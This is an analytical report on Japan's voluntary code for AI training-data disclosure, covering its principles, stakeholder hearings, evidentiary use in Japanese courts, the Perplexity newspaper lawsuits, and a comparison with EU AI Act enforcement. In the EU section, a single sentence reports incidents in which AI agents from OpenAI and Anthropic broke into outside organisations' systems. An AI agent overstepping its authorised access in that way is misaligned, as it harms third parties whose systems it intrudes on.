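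Amending the exception itself would involve harder choices. A legal right to opt out through robots.txt would require little change from companies that already obey it, but would mainly benefit people who control their own websites. A permission requirement would protect every creator, but developers would have to find the owners of perhaps billions of items. In BSA's view, parliament meant to avoid that burden.

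Parliament could instead allow training but require payment. This would avoid individual negotiations, but someone would have to decide how to divide the money. BSA told the panel that content from any one web address has very little effect on a model's output. Tamura agreed about individual items, but replied that many pictures of Doraemon together can have a considerable effect. Tamura was discussing infringing output, but the reply suggests that payment would be easier to calculate for a large catalogue than for a single drawing.

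Any such amendment would apply only to copying in Japan, so most of the burden might fall on Japanese developers, although the newspapers and CODA were particularly concerned about foreign companies. Parliament could avoid this by imposing duties on anyone who offers an AI service in Japan, but that would regulate the service rather than change what Article 30-4 allows.

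## Was the code meant to help creators bring claims?

The code was partly meant to help creators bring claims. The government wrote Principle 2 for people enforcing their rights or preparing to, and kept it even though parts of the technology industry wanted it removed. Principle 1 has a broader purpose, since companies publish the same outline for everyone, whether or not there is a dispute. Principle 3 is for users, who must promise not to use the answer for litigation.

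### The official aim

According to the National Diet Library, the final code's stated aim is to reconcile progress in generative AI with proper protection of intellectual property, and so to secure a safe environment for rights holders and users. That aim does not include lawsuits or compensation, and it barely changed between the first draft and the last.

Officials described the aim in similar terms. In the Cabinet Office minutes of 18 August 2026, Nakahara, the head of the secretariat, said the ultimate goal was a virtuous circle between the growth of AI businesses and the creativity of rights holders. He also pointed out that Prime Minister Takaichi's government counts both content and generative AI among its 17 priority fields. The government therefore had reason to avoid presenting the code as something either side could use against the other. Onoda, the minister responsible, instead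 stressed users' confidence.

Okumura, the Keio University professor on the panel, thought reassuring users was the most important aim. In December 2025 Okumura cited Disney's new agreement with OpenAI, saying it mattered because people could make videos of Disney characters without fearing a lawsuit.

Still, some parts of Principle 1 are meant to help copyright owners. Under the consultation draft, companies were to publish each crawler's practices so that owners could take "appropriate measures", and to set up a contact point so that owners could get timely relief. These items help an owner block a crawler or send a complaint, which may settle a matter without a lawsuit.

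### What the wording of Principle 2 suggests

The best evidence that the government wanted to help creators bring claims is that Principle 2 reserves answers for people who are in legal proceedings or preparing for them. A government that wanted only to inform the public would have had no reason to add this restriction.

The consultation draft also told companies to answer promptly and in as much detail as possible, so as not to obstruct the realisation of the requester's rights. It listed two court procedures as other ways to collect information after filing a lawsuit: written questions to the opposing party and an application for an order to produce documents. This suggests the drafters saw a disclosure request as one more way to gather information for a case. However, the list also appears under Principle 3, whose users promise not to litigate, so the drafters may have meant it only as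 a reminder.

The technology association BSA wrote on 20 August that the secretariat had been following a Californian bill that would have required developers to disclose, at a copyright owner's request, which works they had used for training. This does not show that the drafters copied the bill, and Principle 2 covers web addresses, not works.

### How the requests shrank in December 2025

The first draft, which the panel discussed on 12 December 2025, gave people with claims much more. They could ask for details of any item in the public outline, and the company would also give its own opinion. The minutes of that meeting, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第10回）* (2025), show that several members doubted this would work.

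Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, pointed out that a company accepting Principle 2 would be promising in advance to give details to anyone about to sue it. Companies normally decide what to tell an opponent, and when, as part of their litigation strategy. Another member, Nakahara (not the head of the secretariat, who has the same surname), expected copyright owners to use the answers to claim damages from AI companies themselves. Nakahara asked how the requests would fit with the existing rules on evidence, and whether a company could refuse simply because the requester was its opponent.

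Okumura feared that start-ups without legal staff would give incomplete answers and make disputes more confused, and wanted the code to state clearly that companies could refuse in such cases. Okumura was also unsure whether "details" might include the training logs themselves, which would be a far heavier demand than confirming that the company kept logs.

Okada also noticed a loophole. A creator could prompt an AI to generate something like their own work and then ask about it as a user under Principle 3. This would avoid the conditions in Principle 2, including the promise to use the answer only for a stated purpose.

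The secretariat had changed the draft by the time public consultation opened on 26 December:

- Principle 2 now covered only whether the data included a given web address or similar information and, if a provider could not answer, the name of the model's developer.
- A company that was itself the requester's opponent could take its litigation strategy into account.
- Users asking under Principle 3 had to promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings.
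- Suggested limits of five items per request and one request per week gave way to limits without numbers.

The first two changes clearly favoured companies. The third did too, but it also suggests that the secretariat was willing to let people use companies' answers under Principle 2 in court. When Okada showed that people could use Principle 3 to gather material for a claim, the secretariat banned this under Principle 3 but did not add the same ban to Principle 2.

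The ban puzzled some respondents to the consultation. One asked whether users would have to keep an answer out of court even if it revealed that a company had trained its model on pirated works or leaked documents. The government kept the ban. The consultation draft had listed the treatment of Principles 2 and 3 as an open question, so the government could have dropped either after hearing the responses.

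### Creators wanted help before filing a lawsuit

At the hearings in April 2026, copyright owners described Principle 2 as a way to decide whether to sue. The newspaper association mentioned the lawsuits that the *Yomiuri*, the *Asahi* and the *Nikkei* had brought against Perplexity, an AI search company. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes of 21 April, it said that collecting and analysing the evidence before filing had taken a lot of time and staff. It added that its members suspected many other companies but could not investigate them all, and that disclosures under the code would help them identify the serious cases.

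The association therefore wanted "preparing" a lawsuit to include considering one. One respondent to the consultation similarly argued that people need information about training data before they can prepare a case. The government adopted neither suggestion. As a result, Principle 2 is more useful to a newspaper that has already hired lawyers than to an illustrator wondering whether to consult a lawyer.

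Two days later, book and magazine publishers told the panel that Principles 2 and 3 would help establish infringement and should stay. Some companies had argued that the requests were unnecessary because there were no serious disputes. The publishers answered that many owners had given up because they could not afford to sue. This is a fair reply, since lawsuits could be rare either because owners have no complaints or because they lack the money to sue. According to the same Cabinet Office minutes, broadcasters said that a company should tell an owner considering a lawsuit whether it used the owner's content.

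IFPI, the record industry's international federation, asked for the most. It wanted enough transparency for rights holders to enforce their rights themselves, including a complete record of the training data. It asked the government to ban fees and limits on the number of requests, and to delete the condition that companies need to check only information they can easily access. The final code still allows fees and limits, and it keeps the condition. The government evidently meant to give claimants some help, but much less than they would need to examine a whole training dataset.

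Creators also had aims other than litigation. The newspapers hoped that knowing how companies used their articles would lead to licences and save both sides money. A publisher might use an answer under Principle 2 to support a demand for payment without going to court, provided it had stated that purpose in its request.

### Companies feared a private version of court disclosure

BSA asked the government at the hearing to delete Principles 2 and 3. It argued that courts should judge infringement mainly by examining the output, and that requests under these principles would give one side an advantage in a dispute. In August it added that companies would have to answer before anyone had checked whether the requester had a valid claim. BSA feared this would make it harder for companies to defend themselves and encourage abusive lawsuits.

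That argument would be stronger if companies had to answer, but the code lets them refuse with an explanation, and a company facing a lawsuit can consider its own defence before responding. BSA is right that nobody independent checks the claim beforehand, but this also means nobody can order the company to reply.

ABEJA, speaking for the start-ups, asked whether it was fair for the government to create a special route to evidence for copyright and AI. People in many kinds of dispute, including those who have been physically injured, struggle to get evidence from the other side, and ABEJA argued that copyright is surely less important than life. It also argued that Article 30-4 gives works used for training no more protection than measurements from a sensor.

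The comparison with sensor data is correct only where Article 30-4 applies, and an artist may need information from the developer to tell whether it does. The question about other kinds of dispute is harder to answer. The drafters could reply that AI companies copy from vast numbers of people who have never dealt with them, but the code does not include this argument.

ABEJA also raised a practical objection, that a small company would have to judge whether the requester really owned the work and needed the information. Tamura, another panel member, suggested that companies could turn away only people who were clearly not the owners. ABEJA replied that a conscientious company could not decide so casually, because accepting one person as the owner might mean rejecting another. It conceded that companies could technically say whether a site's top-level domain was on their crawling list, which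 is close to the typical question in the code.

The Japan Intellectual Property Association thought companies would have little incentive to answer, since they would not normally volunteer information that could hurt them in court. It proposed limiting Principle 3 to protecting users and considering whether to merge it with Principle 2.

ABEJA saw no use for Principle 3, because a user who notices a resemblance can choose not to publish the output. Ueno, the copyright scholar on the panel, asked what a user could do if a complaint came after publication, since Principle 2 is for people asserting their own rights. ABEJA suggested that the user could ask a court to declare them not liable and use the court's procedures to get information. Going to court to find out where a model's training data came from would be expensive for someone who made one picture for a blog.

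These hearings show that both sides expected people to use Principle 2 in disputes. The secretariat kept the principle after listening to both sides, so it must have accepted that use.

### Whom the August revision favoured

The revision that the panel approved on 18 August mostly favoured companies.

| Change | Who gained most |
|---|---|
| Excluded most contractors, pure researchers and certain systems for one client or industry | Companies |
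| Stated that the code is not legally binding | Companies |
| Named safety and security information, alongside trade secrets, as sensitive | Companies |
| Accepted technical impossibility as an explanation if the company gives grounds | Companies, especially those with few records |
| Deleted the open-source exception | Creators |
| Deleted the reference to the EU's AI Act | Companies, slightly |
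| Stated that the code does not restrict separate legal procedures | Creators |

The narrower scope probably matters most, because a creator cannot expect an answer from a business the code does not cover. Takenaka, a panel member who had worried about the effect on robotics and other industrial AI, praised the change. Yosuke Okada, the member from the AI industry, said companies would find the new version easier to follow.

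The security exemption is a smaller change than it seems, because the consultation draft already said that it did not force companies to disclose their information, "including but not limited to" trade secrets. The August text names a narrower category but repeats the protection under each principle, so a company can cite it more easily when refusing a request.

Deleting the open-source exception helped creators more than the other changes did. Under the earlier text, if using open-source software made it difficult for a company to answer, the company could describe the software and its licence instead. The exception covered disclosure requests as well as the outline, so an illustrator asking about her portfolio site might have received a link to a software licence. Companies had also questioned the exception, so its removal was not purely a concession to creators.

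The secretariat said it removed the EU reference to prevent misunderstandings, since the code is only soft law. ABEJA had complained that the draft looked like the EU's rules but required more public disclosure, and that the EU had nothing like Principles 2 and 3. Without the reference, creators can no longer point to EU law as a guide to what the drafters intended, but none of the items in the outline depended on the reference.

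The revision also added a list of creative content to Principle 2, from films and manga to computer programs. The secretariat said it did this to clarify that the principle concerns intellectual property. This supports the view that the government intended Principle 2 for enforcing intellectual property rights, not as a general way to investigate AI companies.

### Would a company help its opponent?

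On 18 August, Atsushi Okada still doubted that companies would voluntarily answer an opponent. Okada supported taking a first step anyway, but wanted the government to check regularly how the code was working and update it.

The secretariat replied that Principles 2 and 3 rested on the hope that the parties would deal with each other voluntarily and constructively, outside court procedures. It said it would watch what happened and consider legislation if necessary.

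This exchange is the clearest statement of what the secretariat wanted from Principle 2. It expected creators with claims to use the requests, but hoped the answers would lead to a conversation or a settlement. For example, a company might tell an artist that it had never collected from her site, and she might then drop a weak claim. Or it might confirm that it had, and offer to filter out her characters. The secretariat gave no reason to think a company would hand over damaging facts to someone determined to sue it.

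### A code without penalties

Critics thought the code trusted companies too much. In *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* (2026) called the code "gutted" regulation and argued that it strongly reflected what businesses wanted and neglected creators' rights. Amber V (2026) reports in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that many Japanese users welcomed the effort but doubted that large foreign companies would comply without penalties.

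*Akahata* is right that the code has no penalties and that companies won most of the August changes. But they did not win the removal of Principles 2 and 3, the main change BSA wanted. Both articles also overstate the usefulness of the requests by describing them as a way to learn whether training data includes a particular work, when the question is about a web address.

Fukui, a panel member, had made a more detailed criticism in December, calling the code doubly voluntary because a company can ignore it, or accept it and then explain why it will not follow parts of it. Fukui shared the worry that only Japanese companies would comply, and argued that companies follow such codes when they face some legal risk. Disney, for instance, could negotiate with OpenAI knowing that it could also sue. Fukui thought the law would have to require a minimum of transparency and respect for robots.txt.

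The anti-piracy body CODA had experienced this imbalance in its talks with OpenAI about the video generator Sora 2. It compared the two sides to a major-league baseball team and a Little League team. Even so, CODA wanted the government to adopt the code quickly, see how it worked and legislate if there were problems. Broadcasters and record companies also preferred to start with the code.

Takenaka made the fullest case against penalties, arguing that they would require expensive government investigations of companies and that Japan lacks the enforcement system the EU built for its privacy law. Foreign companies might also decide that Japan's shrinking market was not worth the trouble. Takenaka preferred light rules for training and strict enforcement against infringing output, and opposed moving to regulation even if the code's results were disappointing. But an owner may still need to know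 what the model was trained on in order to act against infringing output, so strict enforcement does not remove the need for disclosure.

The secretariat's argument was more about timing. Nakahara, its head, told the December meeting that the government had received a great many comments expressing concern about copyright infringement, so doing nothing was unacceptable. Binding regulation would probably need a new law for the AI business, whereas a code could fit within the AI Promotion Act. Nakahara also expected companies that disclosed more to benefit from customers' trust.

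That incentive is plausible for the public outline, which customers can read before choosing a supplier. It is weaker for Principle 2, since answering one artist's request may expose the company to a lawsuit without attracting any customers. A company could still gain some goodwill by announcing that it answers such requests.

Okada gave a better reason to begin with a voluntary code. The public list and the companies' explanations would show which companies complied, which explained why they didn't, and which stayed away, and parliament could use that record if it later considered legislation. Creators would benefit from this only if they recorded their unanswered requests, because the secretariat does not handle complaints.

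## What would a company's answer prove in a Japanese court?

A creator can use an answer under Principle 2 as evidence in a lawsuit if she named that purpose in her request. How much it proves depends on her claim. If a manga artist sues because AI output copies her drawing, a "yes" about her website can help show that the output drew on her work. If she sues because a developer copied the drawing for training, the same answer helps prove the copying but does little to show whether Article 30-4 allowed it.

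A company's email or letter is ordinary documentary evidence, and Japanese judges decide for themselves how much weight to give it. It does not bind the company the way an admission made during the proceedings would. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that claimants must prove a fact to a high degree of probability, so that an ordinary person would have no doubt about it.

### Claims over output

The artist has to prove that she owns the copyright in her drawing, that the output is similar to it, and that the output depends on it.

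The company's answer has no bearing on similarity, because the judge decides that by comparing the two pictures. Ueno cites a 2001 Supreme Court judgment for the test, which is whether people can directly perceive the earlier work's essential expressive features in the later one. In that case, a writer sued over the narration of a television programme about a folk-song contest. The writer lost because the narration shared facts and ideas with the opening of the writer's book, but not its protected expression.

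The requirement of dependence protects people who create something similar on their own. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim over the song "One Rainy Night in Tokyo" because its composer had no occasion to encounter the older song. Because claimants can rarely prove directly what a defendant had seen or heard, courts infer dependence from evidence of access to the work or from a similarity too close to be a coincidence.

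With AI, the person who typed the prompt may never have seen the drawing. The General Understanding, which Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) still cites for the criteria of infringement, deals with three situations:

- The user knew the drawing and generated something that shares its expression, for example by uploading it or typing its title. Dependence exists, whatever the training data contained.
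- The user did not know the drawing, but the developer trained the model on it. A court would normally presume dependence.
- The user did not know the drawing and the developer did not train the model on it. The resemblance is a coincidence, and there is no infringement.

Experts had disagreed for years about whether training on a work should be enough to establish dependence. According to Ueno, a government committee recorded both sides in 2017. Some argued that if courts denied dependence whenever someone used AI, people could use it to copy works without liability, or falsely claim to have used it. Others replied that a model may reduce a work to numbers that preserve only its ideas. They feared that if access alone were enough, people could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had created their work independently. Okumura, who later joined the panel on the code, would find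 dependence only if the model retains the work's expression.

The General Understanding lets the user rebut the presumption by showing that technical measures, such as an output filter, prevent the model from reproducing the expression in the works it was trained on. One footnote records the opposing opinion that such measures can show only that the user was not negligent. Rebuttal would be difficult in the artist's case, because she already has an output that closely resembles her drawing.

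She may not need the company's answer. The General Understanding points out that a high degree of similarity can establish dependence without disclosure of training data. If the output repeats an unusual costume, a facial scar and the layout of a whole page, a judge is unlikely to believe it was a coincidence. Disclosure matters more when the output shares protected expression with her work but is simple enough that two artists might have drawn it independently.

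### Claims over training

In a claim over training, the artist must prove that the developer copied her drawing, but she does not need to find an output that resembles it. Under Article 114-2 of the Copyright Act, a defendant who disputes the claimant's description of the infringing copies must explain what it did, unless it has an adequate reason not to.

Once the artist has proved the copying, the company can use Article 30-4 as a defence. Japanese courts generally make each side prove the facts needed to apply a rule in its favour. The company would have to show that it used the drawing without an enjoyment purpose and only as far as necessary. If it succeeded, the artist would have to show that the proviso applies. No court appears to have tested this division of the burden of proof in a case about AI training.

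The rule that the company bears the burden of proof may be hard to apply to enjoyment purpose, because the company would have to prove that it had none. It would probably begin by showing that it copied the artist's drawing to train a general model. A judge might then expect the artist to produce some evidence that the company also had an enjoyment purpose, even if the burden of proof formally stays with the company.

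The proviso requires a judgement about what is unreasonable, so each side would probably have to prove the facts that support its position. For instance, a publisher would show that it sells a dataset for analysis, and the developer might show that its own collection does not share the dataset's creative selection.

| Point in dispute | Who probably has to prove it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
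| Similarity of the output | The artist | Where style ends and protected expression begins |
| Dependence of the output | The artist, who can rely on an inference | Whether technical safeguards can rebut the inference |
| Copying for training | The artist | How much detail a company that denies it has to give |
| No enjoyment purpose | The company | How much evidence of a second purpose the artist has to produce |
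| Unreasonable prejudice under the proviso | The artist, for the facts that show prejudice | Which interests of the copyright owner count |

### The company answers "yes"

Suppose the company confirms that its crawler covered website A, where the artist posts her work. In a claim over output, this is evidence that the model had access to the drawing. But it doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on the drawing itself, which the General Understanding requires for its presumption. A judge could infer this more easily if website A is the artist's own portfolio than if it is a large platform. If the output also closely resembles the drawing, the crawl and the resemblance together should often be enough, since courts already combine evidence of access and similarity.

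A "yes" about the domain also does not help the artist if she posted the drawing in June and the developer finished collecting data in March. She should therefore ask when the crawler visited the site and which version of the model used the data. She may find part of the answer in the company's outline, which gives the crawler's collection period.

The answer can also help the artist in a case against someone other than the AI company. A T-shirt seller may truthfully say they never saw the drawing. If the company has answered "yes", the artist can argue that the seller's output depended on her work through the model. She would still need evidence that the seller used that company's system.

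In a claim over training, a "yes" helps prove only that the company copied the drawing. The company can reply that it crawled the whole site for data analysis, which Article 30-4 generally permits. Its answer may even support this defence, because collecting entire domains is typical of general training.

The artist would need different evidence to show an enjoyment purpose, for instance that engineers selected her character drawings for fine-tuning and tested whether the model could reproduce the character. A detailed answer from the company might reveal that her portfolio was one of a handful of sources for a specialised model. Even this would not be conclusive, because the company may have wanted to imitate only her style. A bare "yes" about the domain does not distinguish between these possibilities.

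A company's answer is also less useful in a claim over training if the copying took place abroad. According to the summary of the General Understanding in Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), Japanese law governs a damages claim if the result of the infringement occurred in Japan, and an injunction claim if the use took place there.

### The company answers "no"

Under the General Understanding, evidence that the training data did not include a work counts against dependence. But if a company answers that its training data did not include a particular website, the data may still have included a copy of the work from another site or a purchased dataset.

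If the output is nearly identical to the drawing, the artist can argue that the model must have learned from such a copy. The company, or the user she is suing, would then need evidence about the training data as a whole. A "no" also does not matter if the user included the drawing in the prompt, because the user's knowledge of it is enough.

If the company truthfully answers "no", the artist suing over training has to find another source from which it copied her work. If her server's log shows that the company's crawler downloaded the page, she could use the log to prove the copying and the false answer to cast doubt on the company's other evidence. The company might explain that another crawler had used its name, or that it deleted the page before training. By giving the second explanation, it would admit to making at least a temporary copy.

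### The company refuses to answer

A company may refuse to answer for a legitimate reason, such as protecting a trade secret, so a judge would have little basis for inferring from a refusal that the training data included the drawing. The artist can still rely on close similarity and any other evidence of access if she sues over output, but if she sues over training alone, she may have no evidence of copying and need the court's help to get it.

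Her request may still have a legal effect. A company's liability for output depends partly on whether it knew that infringement was likely, and a letter that includes both the drawing and the near-copy gives it some of that knowledge. A footnote in the General Understanding records a similar opinion about pirated copies. It says a developer is more likely to be liable for the output if the owner has told it that a training item is pirated and it takes no technical measures against reproducing that item. Proof that the company received the artist's letter is therefore worth keeping, even if the company never replies.

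### Questions and orders after a lawsuit begins

The Cabinet Office's final code still mentions other ways to get information, namely written questions under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure and document production orders under Article 221.

Once the artist has sued the AI company, she can use Article 163 to ask whether it trained its model on her drawing. The company does not have to answer questions that are vague, that would take unreasonable time or money to answer, or that concern secrets a witness could refuse to reveal. It also faces no penalty for ignoring a proper question, so an inquiry may achieve little more than a request under the code.

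People who have not yet sued can use a similar procedure. Under Article 132-2, someone who formally notifies a future defendant of a planned lawsuit can send them written questions within four months of the notice. This procedure also has no penalty for not answering, and it excludes questions about trade secrets.

A document production order is stronger, but harder to get. The artist has to identify the document and its holder, summarise its contents, state what it would prove and explain why the holder must produce it. An outsider is unlikely to know the name of a crawling log. If naming the document would be extremely difficult, Article 222 lets her describe it well enough for the holder to recognise it. Judges are still reluctant to approve a general search for anything that might help.

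An earlier answer from the company may be most useful at this stage. If the company has confirmed that it crawled website A, the artist can ask for that domain's records over a particular period instead of the whole training dataset. If the company has stated in its outline that it keeps training logs, it will find it harder to claim that no such records exist.

If a company that is a party to the lawsuit disobeys the order, the court may accept the artist's account of what the document contains. If she cannot reasonably describe its contents or prove her point by other means, the court may accept the fact she wants the document to prove, for example that the training data included her drawing. An AI company that is not a party faces only a fine of up to 200,000 yen, which is a serious weakness if the artist is suing the T-shirt seller. The General Understanding also mentions Article 226,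 which lets a court ask a document's holder to send it, but there is no penalty for refusing.

### The Copyright Act's own document order

Article 114-3 of the Copyright Act lets a court in an infringement case order a party to produce documents needed to prove infringement or calculate damages. The party can refuse only for a legitimate reason. The General Understanding lists such an order among the ways to obtain information about training data, along with orders under the Code of Civil Procedure.

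It presents these orders mainly as a way for the accused user to show that the developer did not train the model on the work. The T-shirt seller might therefore want the AI company's records as much as the artist does. But neither could use Article 114-3 against the company unless it was a party to the lawsuit.

Trade secrets are an obstacle in court too, but a judge has more ways to deal with them than a creator who writes to a company. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, the holder of a document can object to producing it if it contains technical or professional secrets or was meant only for internal use. Under Article 114-3 of the Copyright Act, the judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. In both cases, the judge can inspect the document privately before deciding. In a copyright case, the court can also order the people who see a trade secret to keep it confidential,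 and breaking that order is a crime. A list of licensed datasets that a company would withhold under the code might still reach the artist's lawyer.

Japan has no equivalent of American discovery, in which each side can demand broad categories of relevant material from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial. This particularly disadvantages an artist suing over training, because the best evidence of an enjoyment purpose might be messages between engineers about why they chose certain drawings, and the artist may not know those messages exist.

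If the developer is American, she can ask a US federal court under 28 U.S.C. § 1782 to order it to provide evidence for the Japanese case. The court has discretion to refuse, and she would have to pay lawyers in both countries. No court order can recover a log that the company has permanently deleted.

### What a court could order

A court can grant an injunction against infringing output even if the defendant was not at fault. It can stop the T-shirt seller from selling the design and order the destruction of existing copies. If the AI company is responsible for the output and likely to produce more, the General Understanding suggests that a court could order technical limits, such as blocking certain prompts or preventing output similar to the works used for training. The General Understanding adds in a footnote that claimants may struggle to specify the measures they want. An order to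 block a character's name, for example, would not stop a user who describes the character without naming it.

Damages require intent or negligence. If the seller had no reason to know about the drawing, the artist may be unable to claim damages, but she may recover a reasonable licence fee on the basis that the seller benefited unfairly. If the seller asked the AI company about her website before printing the shirts, learned that it was a training source and went ahead without checking further, the company's answer would make it harder for the seller to argue that they had taken reasonable care.

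The Copyright Act gives courts several ways to calculate damages, including the infringer's profits and the licence fee the owner could have charged. In a case about training, a court might have to estimate the fee for one drawing in a collection of billions, and that fee could be far less than the cost of the lawsuit. A publisher with a large catalogue, or an artist whose work a developer singled out for fine-tuning, would have more to gain from suing.

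A court can order a developer that is likely to infringe again to remove a drawing from its dataset, but an order to destroy the model is much harder to justify. Article 112 of the Copyright Act allows the destruction of things that constitute the infringement, things made by infringing, and equipment used exclusively for infringement. An ordinary model is none of these, partly because it can generate content that does not resemble its training works.

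A model that is highly likely to reproduce a training work may be different, and the General Understanding says such models are likely to be more common when the developer had an enjoyment purpose. The artist would have to prove how the model behaves, for example by testing it repeatedly with neutral prompts, and a "yes" from the company about her domain would not help her prove that.

She might prefer the developer to keep the model but remove the influence of her drawing. According to the General Understanding, courts would not normally order this at present, because it may be technically impossible or as expensive as retraining the model. A filter that blocks copies of her characters is a more realistic remedy.

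### The newspapers' lawsuits against Perplexity

The best-known Japanese lawsuits over generative AI are against the American AI search company Perplexity. Three companies in the Yomiuri newspaper group sued it in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025, according to The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025). They want the court to stop Perplexity from using their articles and award them about 2.17 billion yen.

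Ota and Sasaki (2025), lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, explain how Yomiuri calculated its claim against Perplexity in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴*. Yomiuri alleges that Perplexity took 119,467 articles, and it values the loss at 16,500 yen per article, based on its usual licence fees. That comes to about 1.97 billion yen. Yomiuri then adds 10% for lawyers' fees, the allowance Japanese courts commonly make.

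The Nikkei and the Asahi jointly sued Perplexity in the same court on 26 August 2025, seeking an injunction and 2.2 billion yen each. MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025) reports that they accuse Perplexity of copying and storing their articles since at least June 2024 and repeatedly displaying the copied content to users. According to Ota and Sasaki, the newspapers also allege that Perplexity ignored their robots.txt files and used Nikkei articles available only to paying subscribers.

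Yomiuri's legal claim relies on its rights over copying and transmission to the public, and separately on lost advertising income. The Nikkei and the Asahi add the right of adaptation and a claim under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. They say that Perplexity damaged their reputations by naming them as the source of inaccurate answers.

These allegations concern retrieval more than training, so a disclosure about training data would add little. Perplexity's service finds articles and uses them to answer questions, so the newspapers could win without proving that anyone trained a model on their work. Dependence should also be fairly easy to prove if, as the Nikkei and the Asahi allege, the answers named the newspapers and the titles of their articles.

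Similarity is likely to be the harder issue, since an answer may use only the facts in an article. If the answers contain protected expression, Perplexity might argue that they are minor extracts under Article 47-5. Article 30-4 would not cover the stored copies if Perplexity made them to reproduce that expression.

Ota and Sasaki point out that other laws may protect subscriber-only articles. The articles could qualify under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act as data that a business shares only with selected customers, depending on how the newspaper collects and controls them. Getting around a paywall might also break the law against unauthorised computer access. Neither argument depends on whether Article 30-4 permits the copying.

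Perplexity disputes the claims in both lawsuits, according to two OECD entries from May 2026, *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* and *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use*. The case tracker that includes Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* lists the Nikkei and Asahi case as ongoing. As of early December 2026, neither lawsuit appears to have produced a published judgment.

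The recent Japanese cases over an imitated voice and AI-generated images have even less to do with training. No published Japanese judgment appears to have considered a company's answer under Principle 2 either, which is unsurprising because companies only recently began to join the code.

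## How does Japan's arrangement differ from those of the EU and California?

The three arrangements differ mainly in what a copyright owner can do with the disclosed information. In the EU, owners can reserve their works from commercial data mining, and disclosure helps them check whether a developer respected the reservation. Article 30-4 gives owners in Japan no such right, so disclosure there can help only with licensing talks, public trust and claims that fall outside the article's exception. California also requires a public summary, but federal copyright law determines whether training there is lawful, and American courts are still applying that law case by case.

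### The EU's exception and its opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, mine works for any purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the owner should normally do this in a form that software can read. Both articles require lawful access to the works, which Article 30-4 does not.

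The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires providers of general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including reservations under Article 4. They must publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market. Under a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty, the copyright policy should respect reservations wherever the training takes place.

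The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists helping copyright owners enforce their rights as one purpose of the summary. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the summary will help them assess how far a developer respected the conditions for lawful data mining. The Japanese code's stated aim is less specific.

### What the EU template asks for

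A provider first identifies itself and its model, and gives the approximate amount of each type of training data. For text, it chooses among fewer than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. It must also state when it last collected data.

The provider must then describe its sources, naming each large public dataset (one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for training). It needs to reveal much less about licensed data, because the owners already know about the licences. It must name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known.

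Under the template, a company that crawls the web gives each crawler's name, purpose, behaviour and collection period, and lists the most relevant domains. A large company should list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For a million scraped domains, a large company would list 100,000 and a smaller one 1,000. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of this requirement.

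Ranking by volume favours owners of big sites. A newspaper archive would probably appear on the list, but an illustrator's portfolio of sixty drawings probably would not. The list also leaves out sites that the provider obtained through a public dataset such as Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages. The provider names the dataset instead, and the illustrator has to search it herself.

The last part of the template covers the provider's measures for respecting reservations, including which opt-out methods it recognises, and for removing illegal content.

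### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU duty to publish training-content summaries began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a January 2026 search found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from other developers, plus a similar document for a Microsoft model.

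On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the duties on copyright policies and training summaries, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026). Providers that do not comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their training summaries.

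Many more summaries have now appeared. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group based at Trinity College Dublin, had assessed 39 public summaries as of 7 August and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it believed still needed one (*GPAI Training Transparency*). New models account for some of the increase, but the prospect of fines probably helped.

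The summaries vary widely in quality. The group gave Apertus, a publicly backed Swiss model, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. These grades do not establish whether a company broke the law, because the group also gave credit for optional information. However, the group reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl without giving the version, so owners could not tell which pages it contained. Owners need these details to check whether a company ignored their reservations.

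The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests publicly described so far are about other risks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the AI Office is also investigating the training summaries. As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have announced a fine over a training summary.

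### California's summary and American fair use

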